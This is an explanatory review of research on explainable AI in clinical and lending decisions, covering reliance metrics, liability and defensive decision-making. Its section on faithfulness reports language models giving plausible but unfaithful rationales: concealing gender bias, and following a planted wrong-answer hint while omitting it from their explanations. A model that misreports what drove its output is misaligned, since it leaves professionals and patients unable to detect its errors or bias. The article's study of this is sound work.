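# AI explanations, calibrated trust and liability risk

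## What explanations, calibrated trust and liability mean

Many AI systems recommend a decision and leave a professional to make it. A system might suggest a drug dose to a doctor, advise a loan officer to refuse an application, or give an auditor a list of suspicious entries. An explanation here is any account the user sees of why the system produced its output. The usual argument for explanations is that people who can see the reasons will follow good advice and override bad advice. But the professional is normally responsible for the result, and explanations may also change who is blamed or sued when a decision goes wrong.

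Intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must choose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A badly wrong dose of either can kill. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 such doctors patient records on a computer and asked for both doses. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw a dose from the AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of 17,083 patients. For the rest, they saw the record, the AI dose and, as an explanation, the five patient features that ranked highest in producing that dose. Compared with the record alone, the AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml an hour with it.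 Noradrenaline prescriptions shifted by the same amount in both cases. The explanations therefore added almost nothing to the influence of the advice. The experiment could not settle whether the doctors moved in the right direction, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients.

If the AI recommends far more noradrenaline than the doctor had in mind, an on-screen explanation could affect the decision in two ways, through the doctor's judgement and through concern about legal liability. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) sets out how designers hope explanations will affect judgement: the doctor sees an unsafe recommendation, reads the explanation, notices a flaw in it or finds nothing about this patient that would justify the dose, and rejects the advice. A good explanation could equally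 persuade the doctor that an unusual dose is right. Liability matters because, if the patient dies, a lawyer may ask why the doctor departed from normal practice, or why the doctor ignored a warning that came with reasons. A doctor who expects that question may choose the dose that is easier to defend over the dose that seems best. Most experiments vary either the explanation or the legal risk, not both, so claims about how the two effects combine rest largely on inference.

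### Models and the explanations people see

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. For example, a lender might add points for income and years in the same job, subtract points for each missed payment, and approve applicants who score above a fixed total. The sum itself explains the decision, and the loan officer can redo it by hand.

A black-box model, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, is one whose calculation a person cannot follow, even if none of it is secret. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that even the most complex program could in principle be described completely, but the description would be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. Somebody therefore has to add an explanation, which usually comes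 from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, see a paradox in this. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original and there would be no black box left to explain. But an imperfect match means that the explanation misreports the original to some unknown degree. The warning is fair but not decisive, because, as Blackman and Veerapen observe, all medical science simplifies what it describes and still provides genuine explanations.

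One form of on-screen explanation is feature weights, which list the inputs that counted most, often with a bar or number beside each. The 2023 sepsis experiment used a plain version with five features. The AI Clinician sorts each patient into one of 750 groups and recommends a dose for the group, and the list named the features on which the patient came closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from the list why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the group's dose was a good one. Several doctors complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. LIME, a common method for neural networks, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model around that one case. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates LIME on a medical note and warns that such an approximation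 may not truthfully explain the original model.

For images, the typical explanation is a heatmap, a layer of colour over an X-ray or scan that marks the regions the AI gave the most weight. The radiologist still has to guess what the AI found in those regions.

Other systems explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI screen. One panel of the screen showed the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. Three more panels showed the top five features, the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives. Afterwards, the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data rated the past-patient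 examples 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been higher." Anyone with access to the model can test this explanation by raising the income and running the application again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often.

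Language models also write rationales, which give reasons in ordinary prose, either as a paragraph or a numbered chain. Rationales are the easiest explanations to read and the most like a colleague's reasoning, so they are also easy to misread.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. Even an entirely plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

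Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a clear example of unfaithful explanations from an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked it which of two candidates, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs it picked the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. Then they swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the model should still have favored the younger candidate, now a man. Instead it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations again never mentioned gender, so a hiring manager who read only the explanations would have seen no sign of the bias.

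*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes that information can take from question to answer. In faithful reasoning, it passes through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, there is a direct route that bypasses the written steps, which may look sensible and even fit the answer without having produced it.

Newer commercial models show the same weakness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. One test removed, one at a time, the parts of the question that each reasoning step relied on. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. That figure probably overstates the problem, since clinical evidence overlaps and a sound diagnosis can still hold without one of the signs. The other test provides stronger evidence. It added a line to the prompt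 stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases but followed it anyway. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have the same effect as the hint, and the doctor would read an explanation that cited only symptoms and test results.

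Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, got a similar result from six other models. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. In one case, about a newborn with several malformations, a model cited both the baby's facial features and the mother's substance use. Removing either one didn't change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The same caution about overlapping evidence applies here.

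Which text the user reads also matters. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 open-weight models that write long working notes before answering. Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A busy professional is likely to look at the final answer rather than the notes.

One study suggests that written rationales still carry real information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, with other AI models as the observers. Reading the explanation closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy without it and perfect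 prediction. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly, and a reader has no obvious way to pick those out.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief about how reliable the AI is, while reliance is whether the person follows its advice or overrides it. The two often occur together, but a loan officer short of time may follow advice she doubts, and a doctor may believe the advice and still override it. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of the explanations was significantly linked to how closely they followed the AI's doses, so questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour.

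Trust is calibrated when a person's belief about how often the AI is right matches its actual record. Calibrated reliance is more demanding because it requires following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. A loan officer who correctly believes that an AI is right about 90 applications in 100 has calibrated trust, but if she follows all 100 recommendations, she also follows the ten wrong ones. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding right advice is under-reliance.

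In a simulated ward study by Festor and colleagues, 38 doctors each saw six patients, four with safe AI doses and two with dangerously high or low ones, and said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe doses. The doctors could tell safe doses from unsafe ones, but they made both kinds of error, letting some dangerous advice through and blocking a good deal that was acceptable. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and subtler errors would presumably be harder to catch. These figures can't show whether explanations helped, because every doctor saw explanations.

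### Liability and defensive decisions

Claims against professionals mostly rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the professional owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the harm. The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonably careful professional in the same circumstances. A bad outcome alone does not prove that the professional fell below that standard, because careful decisions sometimes end badly.

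AI complicates this because the standard follows professional practice, and practice is changing. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, the legal scholar Alexander Stremitzer says that doctors might increase their liability by accepting nonstandard AI advice, or that accepting it might itself be the new standard. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that liability also depends partly on jurors' lay judgement.

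Product liability concerns the maker or seller of the AI instead of its user. The injured person bases the claim on a defect in the product, such as a faulty design or a missing warning, and in many legal systems need not prove that the maker was careless. Regulatory enforcement does not require an injured claimant. A medical board can suspend a licence, and a financial regulator can fine a lender for how it refuses loans.

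Liability exposure is the chance that a court or regulator will hold someone legally responsible for a decision, together with the consequences for that person. For a professional, those consequences go beyond damages. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites evidence that lawsuits, and even the threat of them, are associated with psychological and physical strain among physicians. Physicians worried about liability order more tests, refer more patients elsewhere and narrow their practice, which raises costs without any apparent gain in quality.

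Fear of liability can lead people either to follow an AI's advice or to reject it. Defensive rejection means overriding advice one believes is right in order to reduce one's own liability. For example, a doctor finds the AI's case for a high dose of noradrenaline convincing but prescribes the usual dose because colleagues would have done the same. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* argue that the law encourages this because it shields physicians who follow the standard of care. The safest way for them to use medical AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool", so the AI adds least in the cases where it would have improved on normal practice.

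Defensive acceptance is following advice one believes to be wrong, for the same self-protective reason. Here the doctor thinks the dose is too high but accepts it because she imagines being asked at a hearing why she overruled the machine. Blackman and Veerapen discuss the fear that physicians faced with a black box will "dogmatically follow the output of the machine" to escape blame. They are not persuaded that a black box forces physicians to do this, because clinicians have a legal and ethical duty to weigh its output against everything else they know about the patient. But a doctor who fears blame may still follow the output despite that duty.

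The effect of liability fears on a doctor's response to AI advice depends largely on whether the advice matches normal practice. If the AI recommends the usual treatment, a doctor who privately disagrees has two reasons to give in, custom and the AI's advice. If it recommends something unusual, the doctor has reason to reject the advice because it departs from custom, but also reason to accept it because it is on record, so fear of liability alone does not determine the choice.

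Both kinds of defensive behaviour are hard to detect because their definitions depend on what the person privately believes. A doctor who overrides a correct dose out of honest disagreement is under-relying on the AI, but not defensively. The 29% of safe doses that doctors stopped in the simulated ward may reflect caution, habit or a real difference of opinion. Festor and colleagues asked the doctors both how far they agreed with each recommendation and whether they would stop it. Comparing the two answers could reveal a gap between belief and action, but the patient was a mannequin, so the doctors had no reason to fear a lawsuit.

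## How calibrated reliance is measured

Over-reliance is following a wrong AI recommendation, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. Reliance is calibrated when people follow right recommendations and override wrong ones. To count these outcomes, researchers need cases with known answers, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis or loans that borrowers have since repaid.

The simplest measures are rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person overrides. Discernment is how much more often the person follows right recommendations than wrong ones. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance.

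### A worked example

Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes/no decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and is right on 80. A user who always followed it would make 80 correct decisions. The table shows four other users.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 68 | 15 points |
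| Persuaded | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 74 | 0 points |
| Helped | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) | 82 | 55 points |
| Defensive rejecter | 40 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 53 | 15 points |

The baseline user gets 68 decisions right, 60 by following the AI and eight by overriding it. If explanations turn this person into the persuaded user, accuracy rises to 74, and the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But the persuaded user has lost all discernment, following right and wrong advice equally often. The whole gain comes from accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices. Explanations improved their accuracy without making wrong advice easier to spot.

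The helped user shows what designers hope for, and is the only one of the four who does better than the AI alone.

The defensive rejecter has the same 15-point gap as the baseline user but follows only 47 recommendations instead of 72. Defensive rejection would produce this kind of drop in acceptance, which discernment does not explain, but so would honest mistrust of the AI. Defensive acceptance is also hard to identify, because a person who follows nearly every recommendation for self-protection could have exactly the same numbers as the persuaded user. To attribute either pattern to liability, an experimenter has to vary the liability while holding everything else constant, or find out what people privately believed about each recommendation.

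### Separating discernment from willingness

A raw gap in percentage points has a weakness. Near 0% or 100% acceptance there is little room for a gap, so a change in willingness alone can shrink it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a correction. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the same person follows. The theory assumes that each recommendation looks more or less convincing to the person, that right ones look more convincing on average, and that the person accepts everything above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the behaviour:

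d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity d′ measures discernment, and c measures general reluctance to accept advice; c is negative for people inclined to accept it. The baseline user has a d′ of 0.42 and a c of −0.46. The defensive rejecter has nearly the same d′, 0.39, but a c of +0.19. The persuaded user has a d′ of zero and a c of −1.28.

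Berger and colleagues used this split on ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. They were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. In the datasets that included explanations, neither discernment nor willingness to change answers showed a clear overall pattern.

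Whether reluctance to accept AI advice is an error depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person. Accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is much more accurate, even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad, but it can make decisions worse when the person is more accurate.

### Measuring changes of mind

The rates in the table do not show whether the AI changed anybody's mind. A radiologist who had already seen the fracture "follows" the AI when it reports one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because an AI that talks a doctor into an error has done something worse than an AI that merely shares one. Their method is to ask for a decision before the advice and another after it, and to count only the cases where the person's first answer and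 the AI disagreed. This gives two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the baseline user's first answers agreed with the AI in 50 of the 80 cases where it was right and in 10 of the 20 where it was wrong. This user followed correct advice 60 times, but in 50 of those cases the advice only confirmed the first answer. In the other 30 cases where the AI was right, the user's first answer was wrong and the user switched in 10, so relative AI reliance is 33%. In the 10 cases where the AI was wrong and the user's first answer was right, the user kept that answer in eight, so relative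 self-reliance is 80%. A persuaded user with the same first answers would have relative AI reliance of 73% and relative self-reliance of 20%.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with lists of features, but lowered relative self-reliance. A study that reported only one of these measures could make the same explanation look good or bad, depending on which it chose.

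Both measures leave out cases where the user initially agreed with the AI, so neither captures a user spotting an error they shared with the AI, which is one of the best things an explanation could achieve. If the helped user began with the same first answers, four of the wrong recommendations that this user overrode must have been shared errors. The omission also matters for liability because it excludes a clear case of defensive rejection, in which a doctor independently reaches the AI's diagnosis and then retreats to a safer one.

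The two-step procedure may itself change behaviour. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many professionals see the AI's advice before deciding for themselves, and that people who commit to a first answer may stick with it.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how much a person changed their estimate instead of whether they switched. The weight of advice is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 ml and the doctor settles on 150 ml, the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

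The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and for yes/no decisions it can only be 0 or 1. It also does not show whether changing the estimate improved it. For example, a weight of 0.25 is too low if the right dose was 300 ml and too high if it was 100 ml.

### From reliance to decision quality

Schoeffer and colleagues work out how the amount of advice a person follows limits the accuracy of the final decisions. For a person with no discernment, the expected accuracy of yes/no decisions is

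A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

where A is the share of advice the person follows and P is the AI's accuracy. For the persuaded user this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Such a person can never expect to beat the AI, and can only approach its accuracy by following more of its advice.

Choosing well which advice to follow improves accuracy, but only up to a point. If P is the share of an AI's recommendations that are right, a person who follows less than 2P − 1 of them cannot match the AI, however well that person chooses. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 60%. The defensive rejecter follows 47 of 100 recommendations, so even if all 47 were right, only 67 of the 100 decisions would be correct. Fear of liability could therefore cancel the benefit of a good AI even among professionals who are excellent at spotting its mistakes.

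People can also outperform an AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and a person follows 95 of its recommendations, chosen at random, the person will beat the AI about 31% of the time. If people slightly outperform a mediocre AI in an experiment, that is therefore weak evidence that they can identify its errors.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The baseline user makes 12 mistakes by following wrong advice and 20 by overriding right advice, while the persuaded user makes 18 and 8. If following wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as overriding right advice, the persuaded user does more harm overall despite making fewer mistakes.

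*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), scores decisions by their payoff, which can penalize some errors more than others. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case and picks the better of their two answers. The minimum standard is the score from always using the AI or always using the person, whichever is higher. The maximum is the ideal decision-maker's score, and the difference between the minimum and maximum is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

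In the worked example, with one point for each correct decision, the minimum is 80. If the ideal decision-maker could settle every disagreement correctly, the maximum would be 90, because in the other 10 cases both the person and the AI are wrong. The baseline user scores 68, which is 22 short of the maximum. The framework divides this shortfall into two parts by asking how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the user did:

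- The baseline user sided with the AI in 12 of the 40 disagreements. With the same limit, the ideal decision-maker would score 72. The user therefore lost 18 points by siding with the AI too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and four by choosing the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.
- The persuaded user sided with the AI in 30 disagreements, exactly as many as the number in which it was right. Reliance loss is zero, and all 16 points of the shortfall come from choosing the wrong cases.

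The breakdown shows that the persuaded user, who followed so much wrong advice, needs help telling which recommendations are wrong. A designer might respond with warnings that make people more sceptical in general, but these would not provide that help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions and similarly found that most of the loss came from poor discrimination between right and wrong recommendations, rather than from the over-reliance that the original researchers had suspected.

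The maximum is hard to estimate because no real decision-maker could be sure of settling every disagreement correctly, and treating past results as if they had been predictable sets the standard too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases.

### Influence metrics

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures that again include the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Its appropriate reliance score counts correct final answers after a disagreement and cases where the person abandoned an error shared with the AI. When the person keeps a shared answer, the score depends on how their confidence changes. A doctor gets credit for becoming more confident in a right answer after the AI agrees, or less confident in a wrong one.

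Some of these outcomes would occur by chance, so Campagner and colleagues also calculate appropriate influence:

1 − (1 − R) / (1 − E)

The measure compares R, the appropriate reliance score, with E, the score expected if the person's decisions and the AI's were independent. A value of 1 is perfect, zero is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. A separate influence index measures how much closer the person's answers moved to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right.

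They applied the measures to four studies in which clinicians diagnosed real past cases before and after seeing AI advice. Appropriate influence was negative in three studies and only 0.04 in the fourth, even though final decisions agreed with the AI 71% to 81% of the time, which could suggest that the clinicians were using it well. In the study of knee MRI scans, where agreement was 71%, the influence index was about zero. The radiologists mostly kept their first answers, including many that the AI had correctly contradicted.

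The negative scores should be interpreted with some caution. In the X-ray study, AI support doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis, yet appropriate influence was −0.22. This is probably due in part to how the score treats confidence. A doctor who is right, agrees with the AI and is already completely confident cannot become more confident, so the case counts against the score even though nothing went wrong. The study was also small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The metrics are most useful for showing that people can often agree with an AI while being little influenced by it. They are less reliable as an overall grade for the system.

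### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

How far people trust an AI can differ from how far they rely on it, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Asking people about their trust is therefore no substitute for collecting hundreds of decisions with known answers, although it would be much easier.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even with a perfect correlation, a questionnaire would measure only how much advice people accept, not whether they accept the right advice. A user who is persuaded by an explanation but not helped by it might report high trust, while a user who is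 helped might report moderate trust and still make better decisions.

A general trust score is too coarse to reveal defensive decisions, because a doctor may trust a system overall but doubt its advice about one patient.

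## Why explanations can make people accept wrong advice

An explanation that makes advice more convincing helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. In most experiments the AI is right more than half the time, so the average effect can be a small gain that hides the harm.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI, or XAI. In every experiment, people chose between set answers. Haag compared the share they got right, expressing differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' scores typically vary. People who had AI advice with an explanation outscored people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), a moderate effect. They outscored people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01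 to 0.16), which would be less than one percentage point if scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly documented randomisation or the removal of participants after the fact. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the gain was 0.05 in experiments at low risk of bias, which is indistinguishable from zero, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. The high-risk figure is uncertain because it comes from only four experiments, but without them the pooled gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for lists of features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due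 to chance.

The evidence on health professionals is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is better evidence that results vary than of the average effect. Three studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong AI advice. But in some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation of a wrong recommendation, which is the effect designers want.

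Few of these studies resemble ordinary work. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had scripted the AI's advice. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on human-computer interaction also largely neglects realistic decisions. They conclude, too, that getting people to engage with advice is very important but has drawbacks. A participant with 12 test cases and nothing else to do can probably spare more attention than a doctor in a busy clinic, though the doctor has far more reason to care about the answer.

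The average effect can be near zero because people ignore the explanations, as the intensive-care doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment seem to have done. It can also be near zero when explanations strongly influence people, but towards right answers in some cases and wrong ones in others. Haag could not tell which had happened, because too few of the experiments reported enough to test how the AI's accuracy changed the effect.

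### How a wrong explanation persuades

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple account of why explanations would help in some cases and harm in others. A language model is given the facts of a case and writes a recommendation with reasons for it. The reasons depend on what the model has picked up from the case, not on the true answer, which it doesn't have. If the recommendation is wrong, the reasons still support it and are just as fluent. For example, ST-segment elevation, a change in a heart trace, can mean a heart attack, but pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, can produce the same change. A sentence explaining that ST-segment elevation indicates a heart attack sounds equally authoritative whether the patient is having a heart attack or has pericarditis.

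Readers take a convincing explanation as a sign that the recommendation is right. This is sensible with people, because a colleague who is guessing tends to hesitate or hedge, and listeners can use that to judge how much to rely on what they hear. Text from a language model contains far fewer of these cues.

The account can be written as a formula. Suppose a doctor must choose one of five drugs and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, it will recommend any particular wrong drug 6.75% of the time. A recommendation is therefore 0.73/0.0675, or about 10.8, times as likely if the drug is right as it would be if some other drug were right. A doctor who reasons correctly should multiply the odds on the recommended drug by 10.8. Khanna and colleagues suggest that an explanation adds a further multiplier:

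odds after = odds before × 10.8 × exp(λq)

Here q is how convincing the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway this reader. If λ is 0, the multiplier exp(λq) is 1 and the explanation changes nothing. If λ is 0.7 and the explanation is as convincing as possible (q = 1), the multiplier is about 2.

Suppose the doctor initially gives the recommended drug a 30% chance of being right. The advice alone should raise that to 82%, and adding an explanation that doubles the odds raises it to 90%. If the drug is right, the doctor is now closer to the truth. If it is wrong, and the doctor initially gave the right drug a 40% chance, the advice alone cuts that chance to about 10%, and adding the explanation cuts it to about 6%. The doctor makes the same calculation in both cases and can't tell from the explanation whether the advice is right.

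The correct multiplier depends on how much more often right recommendations come with convincing explanations than wrong ones do. If both come with them equally often, a convincing explanation is no evidence that a recommendation is right, and the multiplier should be 1. Khanna and colleagues assume this is true of language models. They did not have anyone rate the explanations, so their experiment tests the assumption's predictions, not the assumption itself.

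### An experiment with medical students

At a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years each worked through 15 prescribing questions from an exam bank. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and then divided the points again. Half the students also saw the model's reasons. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on a pretest. The more points students put on the right drug, the more the researchers paid them and donated to patients.

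When the AI was right, students ended with an average of 87.4% on the correct drug without explanations and 93.7% with them, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, the average was 14.3% without explanations and 9.4% with them, a loss of 4.9 points. Weighted by how often the AI was right, the net effect of explanations was a gain of 3.3 points.

The figures for wrong advice are low partly because many students were wrong to begin with. The paper's results imply that only about three in ten of their first choices in these cases were correct. But the wrong advice also had a large effect even without explanations, shifting the probability students gave the AI's drug by an average of 47.8 points. Explanations increased that shift by about a sixth.

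Khanna and colleagues used each student's change of mind to calculate the AI accuracy that would have justified it. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, which is 15.2 points too high. Students without explanations behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so explanations account for only 4.3 points of this over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%. These averages suggest that explanations multiplied the implied odds of the AI being right by roughly 1.4 when its advice was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. If anything, explanations of right advice were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was too small to protect students from wrong advice.

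Explanations also made students more certain of their answers. The researchers measured certainty by adding up the squared share of points on each drug, which gives 1 for a student who puts every point on one drug and 0.2 for one who spreads them evenly. Explanations raised this score from 0.840 to 0.886 when the AI was wrong and from 0.890 to 0.922 when it was right. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

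The paper's conclusion that explanations damage discernment is weaker. It rests on the finding that explanations increased the shift towards the AI's drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong and 2.3 points when it was right. But students who see right advice have often chosen that drug already, so they have little room to move, and the shift was larger for wrong advice even without explanations. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether students could tell good advice from bad.

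The other concerns uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 in the second, and Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the harm worse. They suggest that a convincing explanation makes students too certain of a drug the AI rated at only 70%. This is plausible, but the 3.5-point difference between the formats is about as large as its margin of error. Students who saw percentages also did better on wrong advice than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without explanations.

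### Who gains and who loses

The effect of an explanation depends heavily on what the person thought beforehand. Among students whose first choice was wrong, explanations of right advice raised the probability they assigned to the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. Explanations of wrong advice cut that probability from 35.7% to 21.3% among students whose first choice was right. When the student's first choice and the AI's advice were both right, there was almost no room for improvement.

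Khanna and colleagues then split the students at the midpoint on two measures, the accuracy of their first answers and their confidence in them. The table shows the effect of explanations in percentage points. The last column weights the two effects by the AI's 73% accuracy.

| Students | AI right | AI wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
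| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The students who gained most were confident and often wrong, while those who lost most from wrong advice were good at the task but unsure of themselves. The latter result fits the formula, in which a doctor with no firm view is easier to sway than one who is nearly certain. It is uncomfortable because doubt is usually what makes a good doctor stop and check.

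Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because students who start with more right answers have more to lose from wrong advice and less to gain from right advice. The groups are small, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. When they tested whether more accurate students lost more from explanations of wrong advice, the difference was large (9.3 points) but not statistically significant.

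### Would it pay to withhold explanations?

Khanna and colleagues use these results to argue against laws that require explanations everywhere, which is how they read the European Union's AI Act. They estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, compared with $2.59 billion (43% more) for explaining only to less competent doctors and $2.42 billion for explaining only when the AI is especially confident.

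The dollar figures do not follow from the paper's own inputs, which are 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. With those inputs, a gain of 3.3 points means 16.5 million fewer errors and a saving of $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published figure. The inputs are also doubtful. The cost per error comes from a study of American malpractice claims, but most errors around the world never lead to a claim. The 3.3 points are a rise in the probability that students gave to the correct drug, not a fall in the number of wrong prescriptions.

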